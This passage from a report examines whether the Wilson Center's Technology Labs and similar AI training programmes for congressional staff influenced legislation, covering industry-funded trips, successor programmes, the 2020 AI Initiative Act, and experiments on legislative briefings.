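The critics' case is strongest where companies do the teaching themselves. *Congressional Staff Mingled With AI Giants Over Summer Break* (David Moore, 2025) found that staff took sponsored trips during the August 2025 recess that included tours and events with Google, Meta, Palantir and SpaceX. In 2026 a technology industry nonprofit flew a dozen aides to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from companies including Google, Nvidia, Dell and Samsung. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded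 Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reported that companies on the itinerary were lobbying Congress to override state AI laws, and that some of the aides worked for members closely involved in AI legislation.

Industry also takes part in university courses. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke at a dinner during Stanford's 2026 boot camp, while Congress was debating limits on chip exports. But academics taught most of the sessions, and staff heard from dozens of other speakers. Stanford HAI and R Street both say they comply with congressional ethics rules. Those rules cover what staff may accept, so a course can follow them and still be one-sided.

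Kosar told Transformer that privately funded fellowships were broadly good, especially when they persuaded skilled people to stay in government, but he asked why Congress didn't hire such people itself. Travis Moore largely agrees, and told Roll Call that the expertise "needs to live in-house". Until Congress pays for that, cutting off outside money would probably leave its staff more dependent on lobbyists. Publishing every donor's name and the amount given would be a better first step.

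### Who was still teaching in 2026?

Stanford, R Street and Georgetown taught congressional staff in 2026, and Georgetown planned another group for spring 2027, according to Georgetown University. The Atlantic Council's programme was still running in autumn 2025, according to its *Fall 2025 Congressional participants*. TechCongress had fellows in office and had closed applications for 2027. Horizon was recruiting until 30 August, according to a Rutgers University notice.

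None of these programs took over the Labs' whole audience. Meridian continued the Labs but included people from outside Congress. R Street offered a course only for Congress, on almost the same schedule as the Labs, and taught it from its own point of view. Stanford has room for about as many people in a year as the Wilson Center admitted to a single series, and participants must be able to leave Washington for three days.

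## Did the Labs affect AI legislation or oversight?

No public evidence links a Technology Lab to a change in any AI law, hearing or oversight letter. This doesn't show that the Labs had no effect, because nobody seems to have checked. No participant survey, before-and-after test or outside evaluation of the Labs appears to be public. No member of Congress or aide appears to have credited a Lab on the record with improving a piece of work.

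For a Lab to affect policy, an aide would have to attend, learn something useful, stay in a job where AI comes up, and use the knowledge there. A member or committee would have to act differently as a result. The Wilson Center published evidence only about attendance.

| Step | What the Wilson Center published | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| An aide attends | Running totals of alumni and participants | Attendance lists by cohort |
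| The aide learns | Nothing beyond the five-session rule | The same test before and after the course |
| The aide stays in a relevant job | Nothing | Job records for alumni |
| The aide uses the knowledge | Nothing | Interviews with alumni and their supervisors |
| A bill, hearing or letter changes | Nothing | Drafts, and accounts from the people who wrote them |

Even a good course would probably produce few visible changes. Suppose that 80% of a 25-person cohort learn something useful, and 70% of those are still in Congress a year later. Of that group, suppose 30% handle an AI bill or hearing, and 10% of those improve it because of the Lab. These percentages are invented, but they give about two improvements for every five cohorts. One improvement to a major law could easily justify the cost, but an outsider would have little chance of noticing it.

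### What the Center reported

The Wilson Center wanted its participants to "make a stronger impact on future policies and regulations". Its reports to Congress listed the Labs' activities but not their results. It came closest to claiming that participants had learned something in its article on the Masterclasses about AI chips, where it called understanding how these chips differ from general-purpose processors "a key learning outcome" but gave no test result or participant's comment.

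The Center also taught members of Congress directly. In March 2023 it announced a monthly "AI Primer" series with the House AI Caucus, a group of members interested in AI. A year later the Center reported that the series also offered congressional staff formal sessions with experts and more candid discussions. Members were also getting short "flash briefings" and one-on-one briefings.

The Primers may have had a better chance of affecting legislation than the Labs did. They could reach members directly, without relying on aides, and members who join an AI caucus are more likely than most to write AI bills. But neither account gives the number of Primers, the attendance or any results. The series was also separate from the Labs, so any success it had would not be evidence that the six-week course worked.

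The Wilson Center had contacts among the aides most involved in AI policy. At its 2020 event *Assessing the AI Agenda*, staff from the House and Senate AI caucuses discussed current proposals and the oversight they expected in the next Congress. The aides were informing the audience, though, and the Center's description of the event does not mention the Labs or anything the aides had learned there.

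Congressional testimony is much easier to trace than the Labs, which were off the record and left no comparable documents. The Wilson Center's *A Year of Insight and Impact* (2022) lists hearings at which its experts testified, including one on critical minerals and another on democracy in Tunisia. Each hearing has a named witness and a transcript, which a researcher can compare with later bills.

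### Could a Lab have shaped the 2020 AI law?

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 is a useful test of the Labs' influence, because Congress wrote it while the AI Lab was running. It became law in January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill. The Act set up a White House office to coordinate federal work on AI and required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to develop a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI systems.

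The timing makes some influence possible, since up to five AI cohorts, or about 125 people, could have finished the course by June 2020. Some of them may have worked for the Act's sponsors or for the committees that handled it.

To link the NIST provision to a Lab, a researcher would first need the name of an aide who worked on the provision and had already taken the course. The researcher would then need to find out what that cohort learned about AI risk and whether the draft changed afterwards. Finally, the aide or a colleague would have to confirm that the class prompted the change.

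Successive versions of a bill, hearing transcripts and sponsors' statements show what changed and which members were involved, but the public record rarely shows which aide suggested a sentence or why. Congressional offices generally keep their working drafts private, and the Center did not publish lists of participants.

Congress could easily have given NIST this job even if the Labs had never existed. NIST was already working on AI standards under a February 2019 executive order. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created in 2018, was also sending lawmakers recommendations while they worked on the bill.

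Interviews would probably be more useful than further searches of the documents. A researcher could ask the aides who negotiated the Act whether any of them took a Lab and remember using what they learned. Their memories might be unreliable after six years, but even one specific account would be better evidence than anything now public.

### Separating the Labs from other influences

Aides chose to apply to the Labs, so those who attended were not typical. An aide whose boss was already planning an AI bill had a good reason to apply. If that bill later passed, it would have followed the Lab, even though the plan for it was the reason the aide attended. Comparing alumni with other congressional staff would therefore tend to exaggerate the Labs' effect.

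The problem is worse for the Advanced AI Lab, which admitted only people who already had training in AI. They would probably know more than the average aide even if the advanced course taught them nothing.

Many aides also get training from several sources. The same person could take a Lab, attend Stanford's boot camp and join one of the think-tank fellowships. The Foundation for American Innovation co-sponsors a network for senior policymakers, with dinners, expert sessions and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies, according to Transformer. If an aide who had attended several programmes improved a bill, each programme could claim credit.

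Lobbyists reach the same offices as the Labs, with far more money. Transformer reported that Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google $16.5 million, while Anthropic and OpenAI spent $6 million between them. Those sums cover every subject the companies lobbied on, but Meta's spending that year was about 35 times the total the Hewlett Foundation gave the Cybersecurity Lab.

Heavy lobbying may make independent teaching more valuable, but the benefit would be hard to detect. An aide who had taken a Lab might recognise a misleading claim in a company's briefing and advise a member to reject an amendment. The bill would then stay as it was, so comparing drafts would not reveal the Lab's effect.

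### What evidence do other programmes offer?

TechCongress has better evidence, mainly because it follows its fellows after they finish. *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) names five out of a group of 14 fellows who took full-time congressional jobs that year. One of them, Connor Sandagata, became a policy adviser to Senator Cynthia Lummis, covering AI, export controls and permits for data centres. Some fellows therefore stayed in jobs where they could use what they knew, which the Wilson Center never showed for Lab alumni.

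TechCongress also says that some fellows "supported" particular legislative efforts. B Cavello worked on algorithmic accountability for Senator Ron Wyden in 2021, and Lacey Strahm worked on national data privacy for Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee in 2022. The claim of support is modest and believable, but TechCongress does not identify a provision that would have been missing without them. The main bills on both subjects in that Congress did not become law.

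Stanford's evidence is closer to the Labs'. *Congressional Boot Camp*, a Stanford HAI booklet for an earlier class, promises participants a certificate of completion, which shows only that they attended. Stanford does not appear to have published a test of what participants learned or a study of what they did next. But its travel disclosures would make such a study easier because they show which staff went and when. A researcher could look up those aides' later jobs and the bills their members sponsored.

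Meridian International Center makes stronger claims for the Labs than the Wilson Center did, with little more evidence. It calls the Labs a "proven" model, and its invitation to a course for diplomats describes the AI curriculum as "valuable" to executive and legislative staff but does not explain the basis for that claim.

In its 2025 annual report, Meridian International Center wrote that 96% of the "emerging leaders" it trained felt readier to work in diplomatic settings. That figure describes Meridian's leadership training in general and does not show whether Lab participants understood AI better. But it suggests that Meridian already collects feedback from some of its participants and could ask Lab alumni similar questions.

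### What do experiments on briefings show?

Research on state legislatures gives some reason to think that neutral information can change lawmakers' positions. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), the political scientist Adam Zelizer tested this with one-on-one briefings, in which a staffer for a state legislature's Veterans Caucus gave lawmakers nonpartisan research on randomly selected bills. The random selection let him separate the effect of a briefing from a lawmaker's existing interest in the subject. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, he said he met about 75 legislators in a Southern state and prepared briefings on 16 real bills.

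Zelizer also studied whether briefing one legislator affected their colleagues. The table gives results for the second of two experiments, from Zelizer's *Supplementary Materials for "Is Position-Taking Contagious?"* (2018). The figures are percentage-point changes in support for a bill, with standard errors in brackets. The adjusted estimates allow for differences between bills and between legislators.

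| Who received the briefing, and from whom | Unadjusted | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| The legislator, from staff | 16.7 (4.8) | 4.4 (3.7) |
| A colleague, from staff | 18.0 (4.4) | 6.4 (3.0) |
| The legislator, from an advocate | 1.4 (4.9) | 0.7 (3.6) |
| A colleague, from an advocate | 5.8 (4.5) | 4.4 (3.0) |

A staff briefing has a large unadjusted effect, but the adjusted effect is about a quarter of the size and could be due to chance. The adjusted effect on colleagues is somewhat clearer. Zelizer (2019, *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow*) argued that lawmakers' positions are linked, so persuading one can change others' positions too. If this also happens in Congress, a single well-informed office could influence more votes than its own.

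Who provides the information may matter too. *Limits of Lobbying* reports four experiments in two states between March 2016 and March 2018, in which a nonpartisan staffer influenced legislators more than a public advocate or professional lobbyists did. This result is encouraging for nonpartisan courses such as the Labs, which compete with company briefings for an aide's attention.

*Caucus Conversations Double Lawmaker Support, But Bills Rarely Change* summarises two more of Zelizer's experiments, published in 2022, on group discussions in a bipartisan caucus. As its title suggests, the discussions doubled lawmakers' support for bills but rarely changed their contents. The AI Primers, which brought members of a caucus together with experts, resemble these discussions more than the Labs do.

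The experiments' results apply only partly to a six-week seminar. The legislators Zelizer studied heard about a particular bill while they could still act on it, whereas an aide in a Lab heard about AI in general, perhaps a year before a relevant bill appeared, and then had to remember the lesson and persuade a member. Members of Congress also have more staff and hear from more lobbyists than most state legislators, so one extra source of information probably influences them less. The results support the idea that briefings can work, but they can't be used to estimate the Labs' effect.

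The political scientists Jesse Crosson, Geoffrey Lorenz, Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman found that House members with more experienced legislative staff tend to be more effective lawmakers. They measured effectiveness by how many bills a member sponsored, how far those bills got and how important they were. Jacob Montgomery and Brendan Nyhan found that members who had employed the same senior aides were more alike in effectiveness and voting than other members were.

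These findings suggest that good aides make members more effective, although effective members may also find it easier to hire and keep good aides. They are weaker evidence that a short course would help. An experienced aide has spent years drafting bills and learning whom to call, and twelve hours of classes can't replace that. A Lab might give an experienced aide useful knowledge, or encourage someone to stay in Congress and specialise in AI. The Center published nothing showing whether either happened.

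The Center could have tested its course with a lottery. Whenever it had more suitable applicants than places, it could have drawn names at random and later compared the people admitted with those turned away. With eight full cohorts and an equal number of unsuccessful applicants, or 400 people in all, it could probably have detected a difference of about 14 percentage points in the share who went on to work on an AI bill. Detecting smaller effects would have required more cohorts, but a short knowledge test could have shown much sooner whether people were learning. Meridian International Center keeps a waiting list for the Labs, so it could still run a lottery if enough people apply.
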